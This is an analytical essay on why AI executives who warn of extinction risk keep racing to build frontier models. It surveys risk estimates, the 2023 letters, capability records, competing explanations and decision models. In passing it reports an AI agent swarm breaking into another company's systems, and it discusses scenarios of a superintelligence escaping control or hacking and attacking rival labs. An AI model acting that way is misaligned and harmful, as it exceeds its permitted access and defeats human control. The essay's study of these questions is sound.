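# Why the AI developers who warn about AI risk are often the ones building it fastest

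## Who warns and who builds

Since the early 2010s, some people who have founded, run or worked for artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Several of them now lead the companies that make the world's most capable AI systems. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk, who called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, runs xAI, which makes Grok.

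Some observers see salesmanship or hypocrisy in developers who warn about AI risk while racing to build AI. Others see a reasonable response to a race that no single company can stop. Any explanation depends first on how strong the pattern is: how many of the leading developers warn about the risk, how many of the people who warn also build AI, and whether the worried companies are ahead of the unworried ones.

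### Terms and stated estimates

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The gravest warnings concern superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning. A modern AI model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights, not from rules that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably identify a model's goals from its weights or set them there. The resulting system may therefore have aims its makers did not intend. If it were also far more capable than people, it might destroy them deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect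 of pursuing something else. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and propose an international halt, so they are among the more worried researchers in the field.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It began around 2009 as shorthand on an internet forum and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Speakers rarely specify which outcomes they include, over what period, or whether they assume that someone first builds human-level AI, so two people who give the same number may be talking about different events.

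Amodei gave the best-known figure on a podcast in October 2023, when he estimated a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The journalist Garrison Lovely reproduces the full answer in his collection of technology executives' statements on existential risk. In that answer, Amodei combines the risks of a fault in the model itself, misuse by people, organisations or states, conflict that AI provokes among them, and a society that cannot cope. The figure therefore covers much more than extinction by a rogue machine, and he gave no time frame for it. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

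Musk's estimates are vaguer still. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, records that he told US senators in September 2023 there was "some chance – above zero" that AI kills everyone, and that in October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and now its Chief AGI Scientist (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level in all areas), gave a range of 5 to 50% in a written question-and-answer session in May 2011 for the chance of human extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI. His figure still circulates as though it were recent.

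Altman has avoided putting a number on the risk. His much-quoted phrase from January 2023, "lights out for all of us", answered a question about the worst case and was not a forecast. In October 2025 he said only that the risk was big enough to take seriously. His strongest warning came in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Scher and colleagues quote that line in 2025 without its date, a common omission in this debate that makes Altman look more consistently alarmed than he has been.

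Averaging these figures makes little sense, but they fall in roughly the same range as those of prominent scientists who don't run a frontier company. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind current AI), said 20% in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the technique, said 10 to 20% in 2024 after allowing for the views of colleagues who worry less, and above 50% on his own judgement alone. Even a 10% chance is high by the standards of other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that regulators in fields such as nuclear power demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and vastly less deadly.

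### The letter and the statement of 2023

Two public documents from the spring of 2023 allow a comparison of what company heads would and would not put their names to.

On 22 March, about a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". No pause followed, and Musk announced xAI in July, less than four months after the letter. Scher and colleagues report that he justified this by saying the race would go on with or without him. This is the replacement argument, which holds that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better that worried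 people build it. Musk could have made the same argument in March, when he signed the letter.

The second document, the Statement on AI Risk, appeared on 30 May 2023, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety hosted it. The one-sentence statement called for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI, and this time the company heads joined them. The Future of Life Institute lists Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah as signatories from Anthropic. The OpenAI signatories included Altman, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the board member Adam D'Angelo, and those from Google DeepMind included Hassabis, Legg and the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. Musk and Microsoft's chief executive did not sign,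 but two co-founders of xAI and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did.

The May statement committed its signatories to nothing. The March letter would have set the leading laboratories back half a year, and their heads did not sign it. Their signatures in May are good evidence that they were willing to call extinction a real possibility, but not of what they would give up to avoid it.

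### A measure of "fastest"

Checking whether the worried companies build fastest requires a measure of AI capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126. The top score had reached 162 by June 2026, after rising about 14 points a year since September 2024.

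Eighteen models held the record between March 2023 and June 2026, counting GPT-4 and every later model that beat all earlier ones. The table lists the companies that built them alongside the other companies that came closest.

| Company | Records | Head signed the May 2023 statement | Record models, or closest approach to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Yes (Altman) | From GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) |
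| Anthropic | 3 | Yes (Amodei) | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Fable 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Yes (Hassabis) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
| xAI | 0 | No | Grok 4, 0.6 points short (July 2025) |
| Meta | 0 | No | Llama 3.1-405B, 1.0 short (July 2024) |
| Alibaba | 0 | No | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 2.7 short (July 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 0 | No | DeepSeek-R1, 3.0 short (January 2025) |

All eighteen records belong to laboratories whose head signed. The pattern is less clear at Google, which owns Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told CBS in April 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, but at a summit in Paris in February 2025 he said that the biggest risk "could be missing out".

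Some of the margins are thin. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 of a point, while Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for each model spans more than six points. In a second Epoch AI table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores slightly above Claude Fable 5, which would take away Anthropic's most recent record. Epoch AI warns that scores shift a little as new results come in, that developers may report only flattering results, and that they can tune a model to particular tests. It runs its own evaluations to limit selective reporting. With a slightly different set of tests, xAI could have held the record in July 2025, which would have added another company run by someone who warns about AI risk. Meta could also have held it in July 2024, which would have been an exception to the pattern.

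If "fastest" instead means improving most quickly, the order changes. xAI's best score rose by 16 points in the seven months to July 2025, and Meta's rose by almost 20 in the year to April 2026. Both companies were catching up, which is easier than leading, but Meta, whose leaders have been the most dismissive of existential risk, has at times improved faster than the frontier.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead passed from one model to another 17 times after February 2024, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. In eight of those cases, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. In the other nine, the lead went to a different company, always one of the same three.

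### Warning against building

The table below sorts prominent people by what they said in public between 2023 and 2025 and by whether they were helping to build frontier models at the time. "Building" here includes supplying chips or capital, since training a frontier model requires both.

| | Build frontier models, or supply or fund them | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Have warned of extinction or a catastrophe on that scale** | Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Hassabis and Legg (Google DeepMind), Musk (xAI) | Hinton, Bengio |
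| **Have dismissed the risk or played it down** | Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | Grady Booch, Timnit Gebru |

People pay much less attention to the lower left cell than to the one above it, so Lovely began his collection with the heads of the largest technology companies. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical" and compared it to people in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. Huang, whose company designs most of the chips that AI developers use for training, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and that it was "no different than how microwaves work". Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's main partner, said the same year that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff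 Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the existential worry in 2024 as "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute.

The people in the lower right cell have little else in common. Booch, an American software engineer, put the probability of doom at about zero in December 2023, although he had signed the pause letter that March. Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the present harms of AI, argues that talk of machines with a will of their own distracts from those harms.

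The pattern is real but partial in the left-hand column. The heads of all three record-setting laboratories warn about AI risk, but the companies that supply them with chips, computing power and money have mostly had leaders who did not. The pattern is weak in the top row. Hundreds of people signed the May 2023 statement and only a handful of them run frontier developers, so most people who warn about AI are not building it fastest, or building it at all. The popular version of the puzzle does not distinguish between these two comparisons.

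The sample is also too small to provide strong statistical evidence. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reviewed the public statements of eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Four of the eight were led by someone who had been warning about AI risk since 2023 or earlier. If three record-holders were drawn at random from the eight, all three would come from those four in 4 of the 56 possible draws, or one in fourteen. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safely. Counting Z.ai as a fifth raises the chance to 10 in 56, or nearly one in five.

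Even this overstates the evidence, because the cases are not independent. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so three of the four worried companies came from one small circle of people who knew each other and read the same books. The eighteen records are not independent either, because a company that holds the lead has the staff and money to take it again.

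Media coverage distorts the picture further, because a chief executive makes headlines more often by saying his product may end the world than by saying it probably won't. The table also has no cell for leaders who say little about the risks. The leaders of Alibaba Cloud rarely discuss extreme risks. DeepSeek's founder hardly speaks in public, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Nobody can infer from this what either company's leaders believe.

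### Who has moved since

Lovely's newest entries date from December 2024, when the developers who had warned about AI risk sounded more cheerful. Altman had said in November 2023 that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". Amodei, asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, replied that he had never liked the term and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Zuckerberg had become slightly less dismissive of the risk. By April 2024 he no longer spoke of hysteria, and said only that nothing the field was working on over the following year came close to posing an existential risk.

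By September 2026 the mood had changed again, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) reports that Amodei argued companies must slow development of their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up, and that Altman accepted that AI could escape human control. They spoke days after Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both their companies, publicly accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. ConsumerAffairs, a consumer news site, lists Hassabis and Musk as supporters of Amodei's call. It also reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, considers fears of losing control real, and that Nadella now thinks AI is worth pursuing only if it benefits humanity and stays under human control.

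Nadella appears to have changed his view the most, though the source for his new position is a journalist's paraphrase. The change may also be smaller than it looks, because in February 2023, four months before he said he was not at all worried, he told CBS that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and that powerful models should first be used where humans are unquestionably in charge. LeCun, who has since left Meta, and Huang have no comparable change of view on record, at least up to late 2025.

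People have moved between the columns less often than between the rows. Musk went from asking for a pause to building within four months. Hinton moved the other way in May 2023, when he left Google and began to warn in public. None of the four company heads in the upper left cell has done the same. As Umoh observes, the limits Amodei proposed in September 2026 depend on the whole industry agreeing to them, and his company keeps competing until it does.

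## The explanations and what each predicts

Most explanations of the worried developers cover either why they warn or why they build, but not both. For example, the theory that the warnings are advertising doesn't explain why the developers are building AI, and the theory that the race would go on regardless doesn't explain why they fear it. Eight explanations recur in the debate, and more than one can be true at once. A founder can sincerely believe a warning and also notice that it attracts job applicants.

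### Why a frightened person might build

The simplest explanation is that the fear and the building both come from the belief that AI will be enormously powerful. Someone who expects machines to outdo people at nearly everything has reason both to fear AI and to devote a career to it, while someone who expects a slightly better search engine has little reason to do either. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes a community of researchers who have written about extinction since the 2000s. Many of them also think that humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of superintelligence, provided someone works out alignment, which means giving an AI system goals and values that fit human ones. They reason that a machine capable of ending humanity could also save it. The science writer Philip Ball makes a similar observation as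 a criticism in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry's boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's great power, so the difference between them is less clear than it looks.

Belief in AI's power explains why worry about AI and eagerness to build it so often occur in the same people, but not which attitude determines what they do. Hinton and Bengio also think AI will be enormously powerful, but neither runs a frontier developer. Huang has bet his company on AI and has said that he never worried about it.

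Uncertainty about the size of the risk can also lead a person both to warn about AI and to keep building it. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). A developer who cannot rule out either 1% or 50% would be reckless to stay silent. They might also think it premature to abandon a technology that could cure diseases, and might hope that working on the strongest models will show which figure is closer to the truth.

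Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, relies partly on this kind of uncertainty in an essay against "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, worried companies would stop building and worried employees would quit, whatever their competitors did. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a critical response by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists among Alexander's points that SURA makes sense only under certain assumptions, including that alignment is very likely to fail, at least in a race. People who are less sure of failure have less reason to quit.

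In most industries, the same uncertainty would be a reason to stop until somebody had an answer. Still, epistemic humility can be tested as an explanation, because developers who continue because they are unsure should slow down as evidence of danger grows. If they carry on in the same way whatever the evidence, uncertainty is not their reason for continuing.

The replacement argument works even for someone who is certain of the danger. Musk used it in 2023 to justify founding xAI, and Alexander has a more demanding version, which he calls plan C. He would prefer an international halt but doubts that it will happen. Failing that, he wants the safety-minded companies to build the most powerful AI with as long a lead as they can get, use that lead to make it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Goedecke adds that being first might matter so much because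 some researchers expect the first self-improving system to pull far enough ahead to stop every other project. It could, for example, hack rival laboratories or send drones against their data centres.

Plan C works only if rivals are willing to go on without the worried company, the company is more careful than they are, it uses its lead for safety rather than sales, and its entry doesn't speed everyone up. A company could put numbers on these conditions to calculate whether to enter the race.

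In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has admired Alexander since his teens, doubts the whole scheme. He compares plan C with an American entrepreneur's openly jingoistic call to win the race. He argues that the two differ in tone but both rest on the claim that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore get it first. Any competitor can make that claim about itself, so it doesn't help an outsider tell who deserves the lead.

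Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a cynic's version in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, developers reason that if somebody else will build the AI anyway, they might as well get rich before dying. Soares and Yudkowsky find a grain of truth in this but think it oversimplifies human psychology.

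Self-selection could produce the pattern without anyone reasoning about rivals. Suppose a thousand people see the danger but differ in how confident they are of managing it. The least confident campaign or find other work, and the most confident start companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, whoever acts tends to be the person who most overrates the benefits. The founders would then be too confident as a group even if the thousand judged the danger correctly on average.

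Sorting can also decide who takes a job. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems of AI safety are hard but within reach of the company's methods, and that if the problems are much harder than that, things look grim for everyone. People who take the hopeful view therefore have a good reason to join that people who take the grim view lack. Selection for optimism predicts that builders will give lower estimates of catastrophe than worried outsiders, but Amodei's estimates are about as high as Bengio's. He may be optimistic about what his own company can do rather than about the world's chances.

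### Pressures on people who already build

A chief executive has to raise billions of dollars, keep thousands of people at work and reassure ministers, and can hardly do so while sounding hopeless. Performative optimism is the confidence executives show because their role requires it, whatever they privately expect. Coxon made the clearest accusation of it when he resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. The Savage Minds opinion piece *Counterfeit Righteousness* quotes the passage with some suspicion, because Amodei published his own call for a slowdown only days later.

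If Coxon is right, the public warnings understate what the leaders fear. Performative optimism would also fit the more cheerful tone several of them had adopted by late 2024. It doesn't explain why they are building AI, since it concerns only the gap between what people think and what they say.

Publicly voicing concern about AI risk also helps a company hire. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists recruitment among the benefits that technology companies get from talk of existential risk, because it makes their work sound important and prestigious. Amodei describes a similar effect with approval. According to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, he wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice they associated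 with the company. He asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few such messages those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. In its IPO filing, Anthropic credited its mission with helping to attract and keep leading researchers. It reportedly had about 5,300 employees, up from roughly 1,000 in November 2024.

The pay, status and like-minded colleagues that help a company recruit worried people also give them reasons to stay. A company that recruits by appealing to concern about AI risk may therefore come to employ many people who are both frightened of AI and comfortable in their jobs. This explanation fits employees better than founders, who had no employer giving them reasons to stay.

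People also adjust their beliefs to fit choices they have already made. An engineer who joined a company to make AI safe, but now spends her days making it faster, can resign, or she can decide that the danger is smaller than she thought or that her company is better than the others. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who expects disaster but gives little weight to his own part in it.

Commitment can also make people more alarmist, according to Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team. In the 2024 Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch, he describes people who make a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise for it, and say something stronger the next time. Eventually they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. The same tendency therefore predicts that warnings will fade in someone committed to building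 AI and grow in someone committed to warning about it. A critic could explain any change of tone by choosing between these commitments afterwards, so self-justification is only worth testing if its proponents say in advance which commitment should dominate.

### Warning as a strategy

In that letter, dated 30 October 2024, Ng mainly argues that people benefit from raising alarm about AI, and he lists five incentives. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including those that release open models, which anyone can download and modify. A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger of their technology to interest investors, on the reasoning that anything powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention. It lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals, or a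 legislator as the public's protector. Finally, it can lead to new rules, which create customers for businesses that help AI companies comply. Ng accuses a prominent backer of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had recently vetoed, of an undisclosed conflict of interest of this kind. An undated copy of the letter, titled *The Psychology of AI Doom*, omits the word "undisclosed".

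Ng says he strongly favours open-source AI. He also cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. His list therefore describes temptations, with almost no evidence about who gave in to them. Several of the temptations apply to academics, campaigners and politicians as much as to companies.

Critics of the companies have turned such motives into three versions of strategic warning, and each needs different evidence.

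*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives the most developed version of the advertising explanation. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology able to cause extinction. Customers who believe that AI can wipe out civilisation, on this argument, will trust it with some work emails. Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He writes that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment. John Thickstun of Cornell University, quoted in the newspaper article *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, dates the practice to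 OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. He says OpenAI has explicitly called its technology dangerous ever since, while implying that it is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status".

Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". If the advertising is accidental, it cannot be why anyone warns, but it could still help explain the pattern. If investors prefer founders who believe AI will be all-powerful, those founders' companies will grow fastest, and many of the most successful builders will be afraid of AI, even if none of them has lied.

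The distraction version comes mainly from AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Timnit Gebru made this argument at a human rights conference in June 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she sees the existential-risk narrative as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, and that she questions the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

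Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, offers an explanation in which the developers could be sincere about the risk. Bristow and colleagues quote her as saying that members of the elite are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Extinction would then be the one harm from AI that feels real to them. In news coverage after Coxon's resignation, Bender also complained about "how expertise is being constructed". Ball develops this point in Prospect, arguing that journalists defer to people from the industry, whether boosters or doomers, and treat everyone else as a sceptic to be heard briefly or not at all.

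The ethics critics are most convincing when they write about consequences. Bristow and colleagues observe that talk of extinction helps companies avoid pressing questions about copyright and surveillance. It also lets companies appear to want regulation while the systems they already sell escape it. Academics who warn of extinction can serve the companies' interests without intending to.

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into premises and test them. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate the policy debate while they recommend self-regulation, it lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of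 extinction caused the investment. A simpler account is that ChatGPT caused it, and that the faster development then caused the worry. Extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Academics and civil society groups signed the May 2023 statement alongside executives, so executives did not have the debate to themselves. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but his affiliation does not remove the gap in the causal argument. That gap weakens the claim that the warnings distract from present harms, but it does not settle whether some executives hope they will.

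Regulatory capture concerns what the companies want from governments. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers letting the people who build AI decide how the state should govern them a more immediate danger than the machines. The usual mechanism is cost, since compulsory tests, licences and audits are a minor expense for a company with billions of dollars but may be fatal to a start-up or an open-source project. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a newer suspicion, that industry leaders called for a slowdown in 2026 to curb their own enormous capital spending on a race that nobody could win. An agreed slowdown would reduce that spending whether or not anyone feared the machines.

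The capture explanation doesn't require a false warning, unlike the crude version of the advertising explanation. A company could believe in the danger, ask for rules against it, and draft those rules so that they hurt its rivals more than itself.

### Alexander's rebuttal

In October, a month after the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slowdown, Alexander (2026) called all three versions "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He gave three reasons.

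He first argues that experts outside the companies worry as much as those inside. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. He also names Hinton, Bengio and several people who left the companies and now warn from outside. This counts against both the advertising version and distraction, because people with nothing to sell give the same warning as people with a product.

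Some of the experts Alexander cites are less independent than he suggests. Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years when he left in 2023. Alexander lists Paul Christiano as a researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, but according to Goedecke, Christiano rejoined OpenAI in September 2026, citing a risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Outside experts can also enjoy the attention that Ng describes. Alexander's argument has little force against the regulatory capture explanation, because a company that wanted rules in its favour would welcome a fear that independent scientists sincerely share.

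Alexander also points out that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. The leaders had no product to advertise then, so their early warnings are strong evidence against the idea that they invented the fear to sell one. The early warnings are weaker evidence about why the leaders speak as they do now, because a person can hold a belief for ten years and still choose when to voice it, how loudly, and in front of which investors. Amodei's views in 2013 are also not evidence of which laws Anthropic wants.

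His last argument is that such plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". This applies best to advertising, since few products sell better after their makers call them lethal, and frightened voters may demand restrictions. But it depends on how audiences respond, and a picture caption in Jacobin had already noted that the executives' repeated warnings had not hurt business. Only the text of the proposals can show whether the argument holds for capture, because warning legislators is foolish if the resulting law would cripple the company but shrewd if it would cripple only others.

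Mowshowitz also writes, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, that companies discourage their current staff from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic, so the most worried employees keep resigning in order to talk. A company that wanted more alarm for its advertising would be unlikely to silence the employees most willing to provide it, but one lobbying for particular rules might, to control the message. Together, Alexander's and Mowshowitz's arguments seriously weaken the theory that the companies made the danger up, but they do much less to weaken the theory that the companies use it. Alexander himself calls regulatory capture the most popular of the three stories.

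### Whether they mean it, whether they are right, and whether they may build

People in this debate often confuse three questions: whether the developers who warn about AI risk are sincere, whether they are right, and whether it is acceptable for them to keep building AI if they are right.

Whether the warnings are sincere and whether they are true are separate questions, and every combination of answers has a defender. Alexander thinks the warnings are sincere and the danger is real. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can testify to what people there believe. But Marcus does not share that belief, and he thinks some of the claims Coxon makes are outside Coxon's expertise. Goedecke insists that the worried researchers have earned the right to be taken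 as sincere, but finds their scenario too silly to believe. Seymour regards the warnings as a pitch and extinction as a fantasy. Samrat X and Sharma hold the least common view, that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may still kill everyone.

AI's own developers often express the most extreme concern about it. Breakthrough Journal points out that some people take this as proof that the danger is serious and others as proof of a hidden motive. Because their concern fits both readings easily, it is only weak evidence for either.

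Sincerity makes the building harder to excuse. An executive who means his warnings believes that he is exposing billions of people to a risk of death they never accepted, while one who warns only for effect thinks his product is safe. Mowshowitz argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" not to. Alexander thinks that a race against less careful companies is such a reason. Both consider the fear sincere and well founded, so learning more about anyone's motives would not settle their dispute. The answer depends on what rivals would do if the worried companies stopped, and on how hard alignment proves to be.

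### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different evidence. Private documents are especially useful, because performative optimism implies that leaders are more afraid in private than in public, and strategic warning implies the reverse. Warnings from before a company existed count against strategic warning, but six other explanations predict them, so they cannot show which of the six is right. This makes them less useful than Alexander's argument might suggest.

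The table treats each explanation separately, but real motives are mixed. For example, a founder who meant his warnings but exaggerated them for investors would match one row in his early writings and another while raising money. An asterisk means that at least one other explanation makes the same prediction in that column. A dash means the explanation predicts nothing in particular.

| Explanation | Warnings before the company existed | Private against public statements | Experts with no company tie | Acts that cost money | Effect of warnings on audiences | Who resigns |
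|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared belief in AI's power | Yes* | Equal fear* | As worried* | Safety spending, but no halt* | – | People who grow surer of disaster* |
| Epistemic humility | Yes* | Equal fear* | As worried* | Pauses when the evidence worsens | – | People who grow surer of disaster* |
| Replacement argument | Yes* | Equal fear* | As worried* | Only those that rivals match or that keep the lead | Rivals carry on regardless | People who stop thinking their company is the safer one |
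| Selection for optimism | Yes* | Equal fear* | Sound more worried* | Safety spending, but no halt* | – | People who grow surer of disaster* |
| Performative optimism | Yes, and blunter than later* | More fear in private | Sound more worried* | – | Open alarm frightens investors and staff | People who want to speak openly |
| Strategic warning: advertising | None, or much milder* | Less fear in private* | Less worried* | None that hurts sales* | Investors and customers pay more | Nobody has to leave in order to warn* |
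| Strategic warning: distraction | None, or much milder* | Less fear in private* | Less worried* | None that hurts sales* | Present harms get less attention | Staff who work on present harms |
| Strategic warning: regulatory capture | None, or much milder* | Less fear in private* | Less worried* | Only rules that cost rivals more | Governments adopt rules that favour large companies | Nobody has to leave in order to warn* |
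| Recruitment incentives | – | Safety stressed most to recruits | – | Those that recruits can see | More applicants and funders who care about safety | Worried staff, once their shares are secure |
| Self-justification | Yes, and blunter than later* | Equal fear* | Sound more worried* | Fewer as time passes | – | Recent arrivals, before habit sets in |

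## Formal models of a worried developer's decision

Someone who sincerely fears AI can calculate that building it is the better choice. Philosophers and economists have published several models of this calculation, and other versions need only school arithmetic. The models show what a worried developer has to believe for the decision to make sense. They can show that an explanation is possible but not that it is true, because a founder may have reasoned as a model describes, or may have wanted to be rich and found the reasoning afterwards.

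### Building now, later or never

Let p be the probability that building superintelligence causes a catastrophe, V the gain if it doesn't, and L the loss if it does, both measured against a world where nobody ever builds it. Building has the higher expected value if (1 − p) × V is greater than p × L, that is, if L/V is less than (1 − p)/p. At p = 10%, the low end of the range Amodei gave in 2023, the limit is 9, so building is better unless a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as success would be good. At p = 25%, the high end of his range, the limit is 3.

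The answer then depends on L/V, which can be very small. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, their life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. The average person would then lose 40 years (L) if a launch failed and gain 1,360 (V) if it succeeded. L/V would be about 0.03, and building would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it immediately killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, L/V would be 2 and the limit would fall to 33%.

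Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying now for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, and Bostrom's later models allow for people valuing each extra century less than the last. His analysis leaves out everyone not yet born. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk but set it aside because of length.

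Counting future generations can reverse the result, because L then includes every life that extinction would prevent. If L/V were 1,000 (an invented figure), building would be the worse choice at any risk above 0.1%. But humanity could also die out without AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the combined risk from other sources, such as synthetic biology. Otherwise, delay tends to raise total risk, because superintelligence could reduce the other risks.

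A developer can also build later, so never building is usually the wrong alternative to compare with building now. Suppose that waiting lowers the risk from p0 to p1 and costs C in postponed benefits. Waiting is then better than building now if (p0 − p1) × (V + L) is greater than C. As an invented example, suppose V and L are both 100 and waiting cuts the risk from 25% to 20%. Building now is worth 50 more than never building, but waiting is worth 60 − C more, so waiting is better if C is less than 10.

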